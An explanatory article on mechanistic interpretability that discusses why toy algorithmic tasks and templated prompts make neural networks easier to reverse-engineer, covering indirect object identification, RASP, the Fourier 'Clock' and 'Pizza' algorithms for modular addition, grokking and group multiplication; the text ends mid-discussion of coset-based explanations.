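# Why algorithmic toy tasks and templated data make neural networks easier to reverse-engineer

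## What is a toy algorithmic task, and what does it mean to reverse-engineer a network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good. The people who train it choose the process and the data, but they do not choose the method the finished network uses to reach its answers, and they usually do not know what that method is. Reverse-engineering a network means explaining its behaviour in terms of the steps its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) carry out. The field that attempts this is called mechanistic interpretability. Many of its most detailed results concern algorithmic tasks, whose correct answers follow from a rule short enough to write as a small program, such as adding two numbers, finding the second-largest item in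 a list, or working out which of two people in a sentence receives a drink. A toy model is a very small network that researchers train on one such task in order to study the network.

On the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared reverse-engineering a network to recovering source code from a compiled program. The comparison is slightly optimistic, because a programmer wrote the source code and divided it into sensible parts, but nobody wrote a readable version of a trained network, and it is an open question how far one exists. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) break the work into three steps: dividing the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. They count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary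 inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

### The parts of a network

Most of the networks in these studies are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or, in a toy task, numbers) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then revises these lists. The weights stay the same after training, while the activations differ from one input to the next, and an explanation has to connect the two.

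Each position in the input has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Components read from this list and add their output to it, so the final list is a sum of contributions that an investigator can examine separately. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current position's list. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list and passes it through a non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero.

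The non-linear step lets a network combine conditions. Nanda's example is the word "sundae", which is likely after "ice cream" but not after "ice rink" or "clotted cream". If the network only added separate contributions from "ice" and "cream", either word alone would raise the score for "sundae", when only the two together should.

At the end, the network turns the list at the last position into one score for every possible next token. These scores are the logits. To get probabilities, one raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The ratio between the probabilities of two answers A and B therefore depends only on the difference between their logits:

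p(A) / p(B) = e^(logit of A − logit of B)

Many studies report a logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. A difference of 0 means the model rates the two answers equally likely, and a difference of 3 means it favors the correct one by odds of about 20 to 1.

An activation may correlate with the answer even if the network doesn't use it, so researchers test a component by removing its contribution and measuring how the output changes. This is called ablation. The simplest method is to set the contribution to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average as a constant. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced each contribution with its average over a set of reference inputs. The choice of reference inputs determines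 what this removes, because the average keeps information the inputs share (for example, that a head is passing on a name) and loses information that differs between them (which name it is).

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. If the claim is correct, the behaviour should survive when everything outside the subset is ablated, and the extent to which it survives is the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues also required the circuit to include everything the network uses for the task (completeness) and nothing irrelevant to it (minimality). A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, for instance if the network has two routes to the same answer and the circuit includes only one.

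A circuit claim also depends on which parts of the network the investigators switch off. Wang and colleagues ablated attention heads but left the MLP layers running, so their claim is about heads in a network whose other parts still work. Heads may also not be the right units to study. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that single heads, like single neurons, often respond to several unrelated things.

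### Two settings under one name

Work on narrow algorithmic tasks comes in two kinds, studies of toy models and studies of circuits in pretrained language models. They are easy to confuse, but the networks they study had very different things to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), mentions modular arithmetic in toy models and a circuit in a pretrained language model in a single sentence of its history, which is reasonable for a history.

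In some studies, researchers train a tiny network from scratch on a single algorithmic task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this with modular addition in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The main network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, each with exactly one right answer, so the researchers could train the network on 30 per cent of them and test it on all the rest. All the structure in the trained network comes from training on this task. Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, meaning that they explain how the network gets from the input to the logits, and check that explanation by examining the weights and activations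 and by ablation.

In the other kind of study, researchers take a network already pretrained to predict the next token in a large amount of ordinary text, and pick out one narrow thing it can do. To isolate this ability, they use templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for a script to fill. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They prompted it with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and they generated all the examples by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

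Nobody trained GPT-2 small specifically for this task. The researchers chose what counted as part of it, and the circuit they found included some attention heads of a type that other researchers had already seen doing something else, continuing repeated sequences.

Predicting ordinary text differs from both because many continuations are acceptable. No short rule determines what follows "She opened the door and", and the likely continuations depend on grammar, facts and style all at once. Templates hide some of this variety but don't remove it. GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the other name in 99.3 per cent of Wang and colleagues' examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. Yet it gave the correct name an average probability of only 49 per cent. Roughly half of its prediction went to continuations that were neither name (perhaps "the" or "her"),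 which a comparison of the two names doesn't measure.

One experiment puts the same task into both settings. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) reduced each sentence to a start marker, three name slots and a marker that prompts the answer. A vocabulary of six names gives 60 such sequences, and Adhikari trained tiny transformers without MLP layers on all of them. A network with a single attention head only learned to split its prediction evenly between the two names in the sequence. A one-layer network with two heads solved every sequence.

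One head's output was closest to the sum of the two names, and the other's was closest to the correct name minus the wrong one. Adding them gives (correct + wrong) + (correct − wrong), or twice the correct name. The match was only approximate, since the second head's output also pointed partly towards the sum. Wang and colleagues' explanation for GPT-2 small uses 26 heads in seven groups.

Adhikari suggests that a broadly trained model may have an overly complex circuit because it has to serve many tasks at once. That may be true, but the tiny network also had an easier task. Its names always appear in the same three positions, so a network can get every answer without detecting a repeated name, by raising the score of each of the first two names and lowering the score of the third by the same amount. Nanda had proposed much the same experiment some years earlier and advised including sequences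 with three different names to rule out trivial solutions, but Adhikari's 60 sequences include none. Training also covered all 60, so perfect accuracy on them doesn't show how the network would handle a new sequence.

### What makes a task tractable

Nanda's proposal comes from a series of posts, written at the turn of 2022–23, in which he listed two hundred open problems for people entering the field. His advice on choosing a task is scattered through them and comes to about eight criteria. Of networks trained from scratch he says that they usually do one task, that the investigator knows the ground truth about the data and the best solution, and that the models are tiny. In a pretrained model, he advises looking for:

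- a task that one could write code to solve
- a predictable structure, so that one can generate prompts
- an answer that is a single token long
- two natural answers, one correct and one incorrect
- a structure that comes up a lot in the training data.

A one-token answer keeps the investigator on one computation, because once a model has produced the first token of a longer answer, the rest is much easier to produce and may depend on other, simpler circuits. Having two natural answers lets the investigator subtract one answer's logit from the other's. When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", part of the logit for "Paris" reflects a general tendency to name a European capital. That tendency also raises the logit for "Rome", so subtracting the "Rome" logit from the "Paris" logit removes it. Structures that are common in the training data are useful to study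 because handling them well improves the model's performance more, so training is likely to devote many of the model's weights to them.

Nanda called such work interpretability "on easy mode" and wrote that he was less excited about algorithmic problems in general than about some of the other categories on his list. He guessed that none of the particular mathematics in the modular-addition network would carry over to other problems. He accepted as reasonable the objection that indirect object identification is a cherry-picked task in a tiny model, but replied that the study had taught him a lot about networks and about methods. He wrote that researchers really want less cherry-picked problems, but that a beginner should start with one selected for being tractable and try the harder ones later.

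Sharkey and colleagues, including Nanda, later put the worry more sharply and called it "streetlight interpretability", after the man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Researchers chose the tasks because they were simple to define and study, so successes on them give a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be. Attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team has since moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards research that it can test on proxy tasks.

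All but one of the criteria fall into three groups. The first is a *known algorithm*, which covers ground truth and a task that one could code. The investigator knows a rule that yields the right answers but still has to find out whether the network follows it. The second is *smallness*, which covers tiny models and training on a single task. Such a network has few components to examine, none of them used for anything else, and often so few possible inputs that one can list them all. The third is *templated data*, which covers predictable structure, one-token answers and a pair of natural answers. A script can produce any number of matched examples from a template and score them all in the same way. The remaining criterion, how often a structure occurs in the training data, affects whether a pretrained model has the skill at all, and hardly matters for a network trained on one task.

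These properties usually occur together because a rule short enough to code is often one that a tiny network can learn, and the same code can generate the examples. The modular-addition network has all three properties. The study of GPT-2 small combines a known algorithm with templated data, but its network has over 100 million weights, far more than a toy model though far fewer than current language models. In either case, we can't tell from a successful explanation alone which property made it possible.

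Adhikari's experiment kept the task and cut the network from 144 heads to two, but it also replaced English sentences with bare symbols, reduced the templates from 15 to two, and trained the network on the task alone instead of pretraining it on text. Any of these changes could account for the simpler circuit, so the experiment doesn't show that the smaller size was responsible. To tell the properties apart, researchers need cases in which only one is missing, such as a small network on a task that has no short rule, or the same network and the same rule with the sentences reworded.

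## How does knowing an algorithm for the task help the investigator?

Suppose a small network reverses words, turning "hey" into "yeh". A program that does this is easy to write, and it gives the investigator hypotheses to test before looking at any weights. Each output position has to fetch the letter from the mirrored position in the input, which suggests a mechanism. Finding that position requires the word's length, so the investigator can look for the length among the activations. The investigator can also predict what ablations should do. If one attention head supplies the length and another fetches the letters, then after the first is ablated, the second should still fetch letters, but from the wrong positions.

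A program for an ordinary computer is only a rough guide, though. It might loop through the word letter by letter, which a transformer can't do because it processes all positions at once in a fixed number of layers. A useful candidate algorithm has to be built from operations that a transformer can perform.

### Drafting candidates in RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language whose operations correspond roughly to parts of a transformer. It has three main kinds of operation. *Select* compares every position with every other and records which pairs meet a condition, much as an attention head determines which positions to attend to. *Aggregate* averages the values at the selected positions, much as a head combines information from the positions it attends to. *Elementwise* operations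 calculate something at each position separately, as an MLP layer does.

Reversing a word takes two lines:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Positions are numbered from 0, so in a three-letter word position 0 selects position 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, and aggregating copies the last letter to the front. The program must first compute the word's length. To do this, every position averages a value that is 1 at the start of the word and 0 elsewhere. In a word of *n* letters this average is 1/*n*, and an elementwise operation turns it into *n*. Because the flip uses this length, the program needs two layers with one head each.

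Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes to check such predictions. Two-layer networks reversed sequences with 99.9 per cent accuracy on average. One-layer networks reached 23.1 per cent, and doubling the number of heads only raised this to 41.2 per cent. In a trained two-layer network, the head in the second layer attended exactly to the positions specified by the program's flip line. The program's first step spreads attention evenly over the sequence to get its length, but the head in the first layer favoured the last position, so the network had apparently found another way to locate the end. By comparing the network with the program, an investigator can see which steps match and which still need explaining.

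For other tasks, the program was a poor guide to what networks learned. The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but networks with one layer sorted just as well. Their attention was spread fairly evenly over the whole input, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that they were probably counting how often each possible token occurred and writing the tokens out in order. This shortcut works because the alphabet is small and fixed, whereas the program would work for any alphabet. Networks could learn the program's attention patterns when training penalised them for departing from those patterns, but ordinary training led to a different solution. So a RASP program shows only that a transformer of a certain size can do a task in a certain way.

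Investigators can also work in the opposite direction and extract the program from the trained network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first rewrite a small transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP. The rewriting is exact if linear steps can replace the network's normalisation steps, but the program is usually far too long to read. They then delete every part whose removal hardly changes the output, and swap the remaining learned tables for simple operations such as "find the same token" where this works. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this shortened the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

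They counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same predictions as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. Extraction succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which they had a network that still worked on inputs longer than those in its training, and on nine of 14 simple formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets). It failed on all six tasks and languages for which no network worked on longer inputs. Researchers had already proposed some of the extracted programs. A network that copies strings, for instance, looked for the earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that came after it. The sorting network, which had to write out its answer one number at a time, looked for the smallest number larger than the one it had just written. This differs from the shortcut in Weiss and colleagues' networks, so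 an investigator can't assume in advance which mechanism a network uses, even for a task as familiar as sorting.

### Modular addition as rotation

A RASP program for modular addition needs only two steps. A head brings the two numbers to the same position, and an elementwise operation adds them and takes the remainder. RASP places no real limit on what an elementwise operation may compute, so the program doesn't explain how a layer of neurons could perform the second step, which is the part that needs explaining.

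The network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered adds two numbers modulo 113. It receives *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and produces its answer at the equals sign. For 50 and 80, the right answer is 17, because 50 + 80 = 130 and 130 − 113 = 17. The network computes this by placing the numbers on circles and adding angles, rather than by memorising a table or subtracting 113 when the sum is too large, as one might expect.

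Each whole number *a* can be placed on a circle, *k* × *a*/113 of a full turn from a fixed starting point, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. Adding 113 to *a* adds *k* whole turns, so 130 lands on the same point as 17, its remainder after division by 113. With w = 2πk/113, the point's coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa).

One of the frequencies in the trained network is *k* = 14. At this frequency, the angle for 50 is 14 × 50 = 700 steps of 1/113 of a turn, which is six whole turns plus 22/113 of a turn. The angle for 80 is 1,120 steps, or nine whole turns plus 103/113. Without the whole turns, the two angles add up to 125/113, which is one whole turn plus 12/113. The angle for 17 also leaves 12/113, because 14 × 17 = 238 = 2 × 113 + 12.

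The network can't add angles directly, because it only has their sines and cosines. Two identities from school trigonometry get around this:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

At frequency 14, the cosine and sine are 0.34 and 0.94 for 50, and 0.85 and −0.53 for 80. The identities give 0.79 and 0.62 for the sum, which are also the cosine and sine for 17.

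The network then has to score every possible answer *c* from 0 to 112. It does this with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input, so the network can store them in its output weights and compute the score as a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

A single frequency would separate the right answer from the closest wrong one by only a tiny margin. At frequency 14, the number 25 sits at 11/113 of a turn, right next to the right answer, 17, and scores 0.998. At every other frequency, some other wrong answer is just as close, because the 113 numbers are always evenly spaced around the circle. The network widens the margin by adding the scores from five frequencies. The table compares the right answer with two wrong ones, giving all five frequencies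 equal weight.

| Frequency *k* | Score of 17 | Score of 25 | Score of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 barely separates 17 from 25, but frequency 35 puts them on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Of the 112 wrong answers, 33 and 1 come closest, with scores of 2.59 each. Using five frequencies instead of one widens the gap between the best and second-best answers from 0.0015 to 2.41. The trained network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally and scales up the sum, so when the scores are converted to probabilities, the right answer's probability is close to 1.

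The multiplication in the first two identities is the hard part for a neural network, since most of its operations only add. An attention head can do it because it multiplies the information at each position by the weight it assigns to that position. In this network, the weight depends on a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, and the information is also made of waves, so the result contains products of waves. Two of the four heads produce such products, at frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two mainly make the incoming waves larger. The non-linear neurons in the MLP layer produce the remaining products.

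### The evidence for the rotation method

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A list without structure would contain a little of every frequency. The network's first weights, which turn each input number into a list of activations, contained substantial amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. The attention weights and the neurons' activations also rose and fell regularly as *a* and *b* changed.

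Regular patterns alone don't show that the network adds angles, so the researchers next looked for the quantities in the formula. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent of the total size. If the network uses the rotation method, the neurons' activity along these directions should follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). It did, with each predicted wave accounting for between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variation across inputs. The full formula, a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies, explained 95 per cent of the variation in more than a million logits with only five adjustable numbers.

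The activity of 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple combination of waves and products of waves at a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of all 433 neurons with these combinations, the network's accuracy stayed the same.

The ablations tested which frequencies mattered to the network's loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer more probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

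That last comparison is the strongest, but the 70 per cent improvement is in a loss already so small that the network got essentially everything right with or without it. Elsewhere in the same work, an ablation makes the loss three to four times larger, and Nanda and colleagues reasonably set this aside because accuracy remains at 100 per cent. Percentage changes in such a small loss should be judged by the same standard whether the loss rises or falls.

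They also trained the same architecture from four other random starting points. Each network used a different set of three or four frequencies (2, 9, 19 and 31 in one, and 40, 44 and 53 in another). Two-layer networks and networks for the moduli 53 and 109 also used variants of the method, although small networks can also learn related algorithms that this formula doesn't fully describe. Networks therefore seem to learn the rotation method regularly, with particular frequencies that depend on chance.

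### What the known rule contributed

Nanda did not expect to find Fourier transforms in this network. His co-author Tom Lieberum noticed the regular waves inside it, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. So knowing the rule "add and take the remainder" was not enough to know how the network computed the answer. An investigator who tested only the obvious candidates would have rejected them all and been left without an explanation.

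Knowing the rule helped investigators interpret the waves once they had found them. Mathematicians have long known that adding remainders works the same way as combining rotations, and that sines and cosines are the natural way to describe both. Someone who sees waves in a network for modular addition can therefore guess what they are for. If the guess is right, the neurons should contain waves in *a* + *b*, as well as in *a* and *b* separately, and the logits should depend only on *a* + *b* − *c*. An investigator can calculate these patterns for every input and compare them with the real activations. An investigator who found the same waves in a network that continues ordinary prose would have had no formula to compare them with.

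Knowing the rule also let investigators distinguish a general method from a memorised one, which is important for a puzzle the same network helped to explain.

### Grokking

Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks sometimes learn to get every training example right quickly but do badly on new ones. Then, after a long period with no apparent progress, they suddenly get the new ones right too. Researchers call this grokking, and Nanda and colleagues credit Power and colleagues with first reporting it in 2022. In the modular-addition network, accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, long after the network had fitted the training pairs.

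From the outside, the network seems to discover the general method all at once. Because they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could check this with two measurements. For the *restricted loss*, they removed everything except the five frequencies from the logits at each stage of training, which shows how well the rotation method already works on its own. For the *excluded loss*, they removed the five frequencies and tested the network on its training examples to see how well it could still do from memory.

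These measurements divide training into three phases. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorises training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 epochs, the ordinary losses on training pairs and unseen pairs hardly change, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall. This is because the network is building the rotation method and increasingly relying on it, even for pairs it had memorised. Performance on unseen pairs jumps only in the third phase, between 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, when the remains of the memorised solution disappear. The rotation method had developed gradually and was already largely in place, but the memorised answers had been interfering with it.

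Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, probably causes this. Memorising takes more weight as the number of examples grows, while the rotation method needs the same amount for any number. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never grokked. The amount of data mattered too. Networks that trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs generalised at once, those with 30 to 50 per cent grokked, and those with 10 or 20 per cent had not grokked after 40,000 epochs.

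One limitation is that the two measurements can't be calculated without knowing the final frequencies. Nanda and colleagues mention an alternative, removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest effect, but this still assumes that the network will end up using waves. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

In a later study, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a slightly different account of the forces involved. They trained a simpler network, without attention, to add modulo 23. It also memorised before it generalised, and it learned pairs that appeared in both orders (3 + 8 and 8 + 3) before pairs that appeared in only one. But its weights were still growing when performance on unseen pairs began to improve, whereas the weights in Nanda and colleagues' network were already shrinking while the rotation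 method formed. He and colleagues conclude that loss minimisation and weight decay act together at this stage, and that weight decay dominates only later. The two networks differ in design, modulus and share of training data, so both accounts could be right.

### Why does training produce waves?

A network could in principle get every answer right with untidy weights that no one would recognise. Researchers have proposed several theories for why training on modular addition produces clean waves instead.

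An early result, from *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), concerns the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. A network's margin on a whole dataset is its smallest margin on any example. Multiplying all the weights by a large number increases the margin without improving the network, so researchers compare networks whose weights have the same total size. For certain kinds of network, if training includes a very weak penalty on large weights, the best possible solution is the one with the largest margin. The paper proved that in such a setting the largest-margin solution to modular addition consists of waves.

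Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the result from adding two numbers to adding any number of them. With enough neurons, each neuron in the largest-margin network uses a single frequency, and every possible frequency has at least one neuron. For two numbers and a modulus of p, 4(p − 1) neurons are enough, which is 448 when p is 113. They also trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47. Its neurons had almost pure waves, spread nearly evenly over all the frequencies.

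Intuitively, waves do well here because adding 1 to both *a* and the answer leaves the task the same, so no pair of numbers is special. A wave keeps its shape when shifted, so a network made of waves can treat all pairs alike. This matters for the margin, which depends on the worst case.

The theorem assumes one hidden layer, an activation function that raises its input to a power, and an unusual measure of weight size. It describes the best solution but doesn't show that training will reach it. It only partly fits Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which had more than 448 neurons but used five of 56 frequencies.

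He and colleagues instead followed the training process. In their network each neuron again settled on a single frequency, and the 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies that exist for the modulus 23. A wave also has a phase, which is the point in its cycle where it starts. In every neuron the phase of the output wave was twice the phase of the input wave. This agrees with the margin theorem, which requires the output phase to equal the sum of the two input phases. Those two phases are the same in this network because both inputs share one set of weights.

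He and colleagues also did an experiment that helps to explain how neurons multiply. The network had trained with ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and after training they replaced it with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4 per cent, which is what guessing would give, with the cube or with no non-linear function. Squaring works because the square of cos(wa) + cos(wb) contains the term 2 cos(wa) cos(wb), which is one of the products in the trigonometric identities. ReLU behaves partly like the absolute value, which treats positive and negative inputs alike as squaring does, and this part is enough to produce the products.

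Each neuron's contribution to the answer also contains unwanted terms, which depend on its phase. He and colleagues proved that these terms largely cancel across neurons if the phases within each frequency are balanced around the circle. For the numbers *x* and *y*, the answers 2*x* and 2*y* still get half as large a boost as the right answer, and the network suppresses them by scaling up all its logits.

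According to He and colleagues, a neuron ends up with one frequency through a competition they call a lottery ticket mechanism. Before training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. If these weights are small and the neuron squares its input, each frequency in each neuron grows almost independently of the others. Its growth rate depends on its current size and on how close its output phase is to twice its input phase. A frequency that starts out large and well aligned grows faster, which makes it larger still, and it soon dwarfs the rest. Because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates, this mechanism would also explain why Nanda and colleagues found different frequencies each time they started from different random weights, although the proof does not cover their transformer.

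Two other papers from 2026 dispute how widely this holds. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) gives cases in which a single neuron trained on the task does not settle on one frequency, even under several variants of the training process. This doesn't contradict the margin theorem, which requires a network far wider than one neuron. The counterexample mainly shows that a neuron's weights, though they still contain waves, need not have a single frequency.

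*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that He and colleagues assume waves are the right description by writing the weights as a sum of waves from the start. Waves can solve modular addition, but training doesn't have to find them. The paper therefore starts from the statistics of the training examples and tries to derive which waves will grow. If this approach also works for other tasks, an investigator might be able to predict a mechanism from the data before examining the network, which Nanda and colleagues could not do for modular addition.

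## Can a plausible algorithm be the wrong explanation?

We can prove mathematically that an algorithm solves a task, but whether a particular network uses that algorithm depends on the network's weights. The rotation method gives the right sum for every pair of numbers, yet in the same year that Nanda and colleagues published their account of it, other researchers found networks that get the same answers in a different way.

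### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer. In another, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value, so its heads could pass information along but could not multiply quantities together. Both networks learned the task, and both represented the numbers as points on circles. The ordinary network then added angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The network with constant attention used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

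The Pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a twelve-hour clock face, 4 and 4, 3 and 5, and 2 and 6 all add up to 8, and their halfway points all lie on the straight line from 4 to 10. Every sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line the halfway point is on. The area closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name.

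With *w* = 2πk/p for frequency *k* and modulus *p*, the two methods score a possible answer *c* as follows:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It doesn't depend on *c*, so the right answer still scores highest unless the factor is zero. On the clock face (p = 12, k = 1), the right answer gets these scores:

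| Inputs | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre, and the Pizza algorithm gives every possible answer a score of 0. It therefore can't distinguish this pair from 2 and 8, which have the same midpoint but add up to 10 instead of 8.

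The halfway point lies in the direction of half the sum, so the network still has to double that angle. It can do this almost without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, one for positive inputs and one for negative. This is why a network whose attention can't multiply can still learn the Pizza.

With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some come close. The main circles in the Pizza network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the extra factor is only 0.03 on the circle with frequency 17, but 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two, so they can make up for the weak one. The network got 32.8 per cent of the answers right when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, and 91.4 per cent with three.

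### Telling the two apart

The formulas suggest a way to tell the algorithms apart. If a network uses the Pizza, its logit for the right answer should depend on *a* − *b*. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with distance irrelevance, which compares how much the right answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference with how much it varies overall. It is near 0 if the difference determines the logit and near 1 if the difference hardly matters.

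They also compared how a logit responds to small changes in the activations that stand for *a* and in those that stand for *b*. A network that simply adds the two should respond in the same way to both. The Clock multiplies the numbers for *a* by those for *b*, so the responses usually differ. The measure, gradient symmetricity, is 100 per cent when the responses always match.

| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
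|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The most direct comparison was to apply both formulas to the network with constant attention, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. An investigator who had only thought of the Clock might have accepted 75 per cent and attributed the rest to noise. Nanda and colleagues' formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in their network, which is more reassuring, but such figures are much easier to interpret with a rival formula for comparison.

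Zhong and colleagues then mixed learned attention weights with constant ones in different proportions to see what favours each method. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza and those with mostly learned attention tended to learn the Clock, with a fairly sharp switch between them. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher proportion of learned attention. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the layers of neurons more than it helps attention. After several tries, they got the Pizza even with ordinary, fully learned attention, in a very wide transformer. Other networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

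Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs arranged numbers in circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. The test for circles was strict, so some of the others may have been close variants. But in some networks the numbers formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

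### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

The Clock and Pizza algorithms came from networks with different designs or training settings. In another case, two teams trained the same kind of network on the same task and gave different explanations of how it worked.

The task comes from group theory. A group is a set of operations that can be combined, including one that changes nothing and, for every operation, one that undoes it. The six ways of rearranging three cards form a group. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives BAC and then BCA. Swapping the last two first gives ACB and then CAB, so the order matters. Addition modulo 59 also forms a group, but its order doesn't matter.

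Both teams used five cards, which can be rearranged in 120 ways. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. It has one hidden layer of neurons and no attention.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the rotation method to any group. A representation of a group assigns a matrix, or square table of numbers, to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. They proposed that the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs, multiplies them with its neurons, and then, for each possible answer, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer. The right answer gives the matrix that changes nothing, which has the largest possible sum along its diagonal, so the network can use that sum as its score. For modular addition,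 the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score.

Their evidence looked strong. Two of the six non-trivial basic representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits. One assigns each rearrangement a 1 or a −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other assigns it a four-by-four matrix. The network's input weights used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, exactly enough for the single number and the matrix's 16 entries. Chughtai and colleagues also found the product matrices in the neurons' activity, and ablating the parts belonging to the two representations ruined the network's performance.

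Stander, Yu and colleagues reproduced the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They also noticed the two representations at first. But they then found that each neuron took only a few distinct values before the ReLU step, and that these values depended on facts such as where a rearrangement puts a particular card. The 120 rearrangements can be grouped by where the first card goes, which gives five sets of 24, called cosets.

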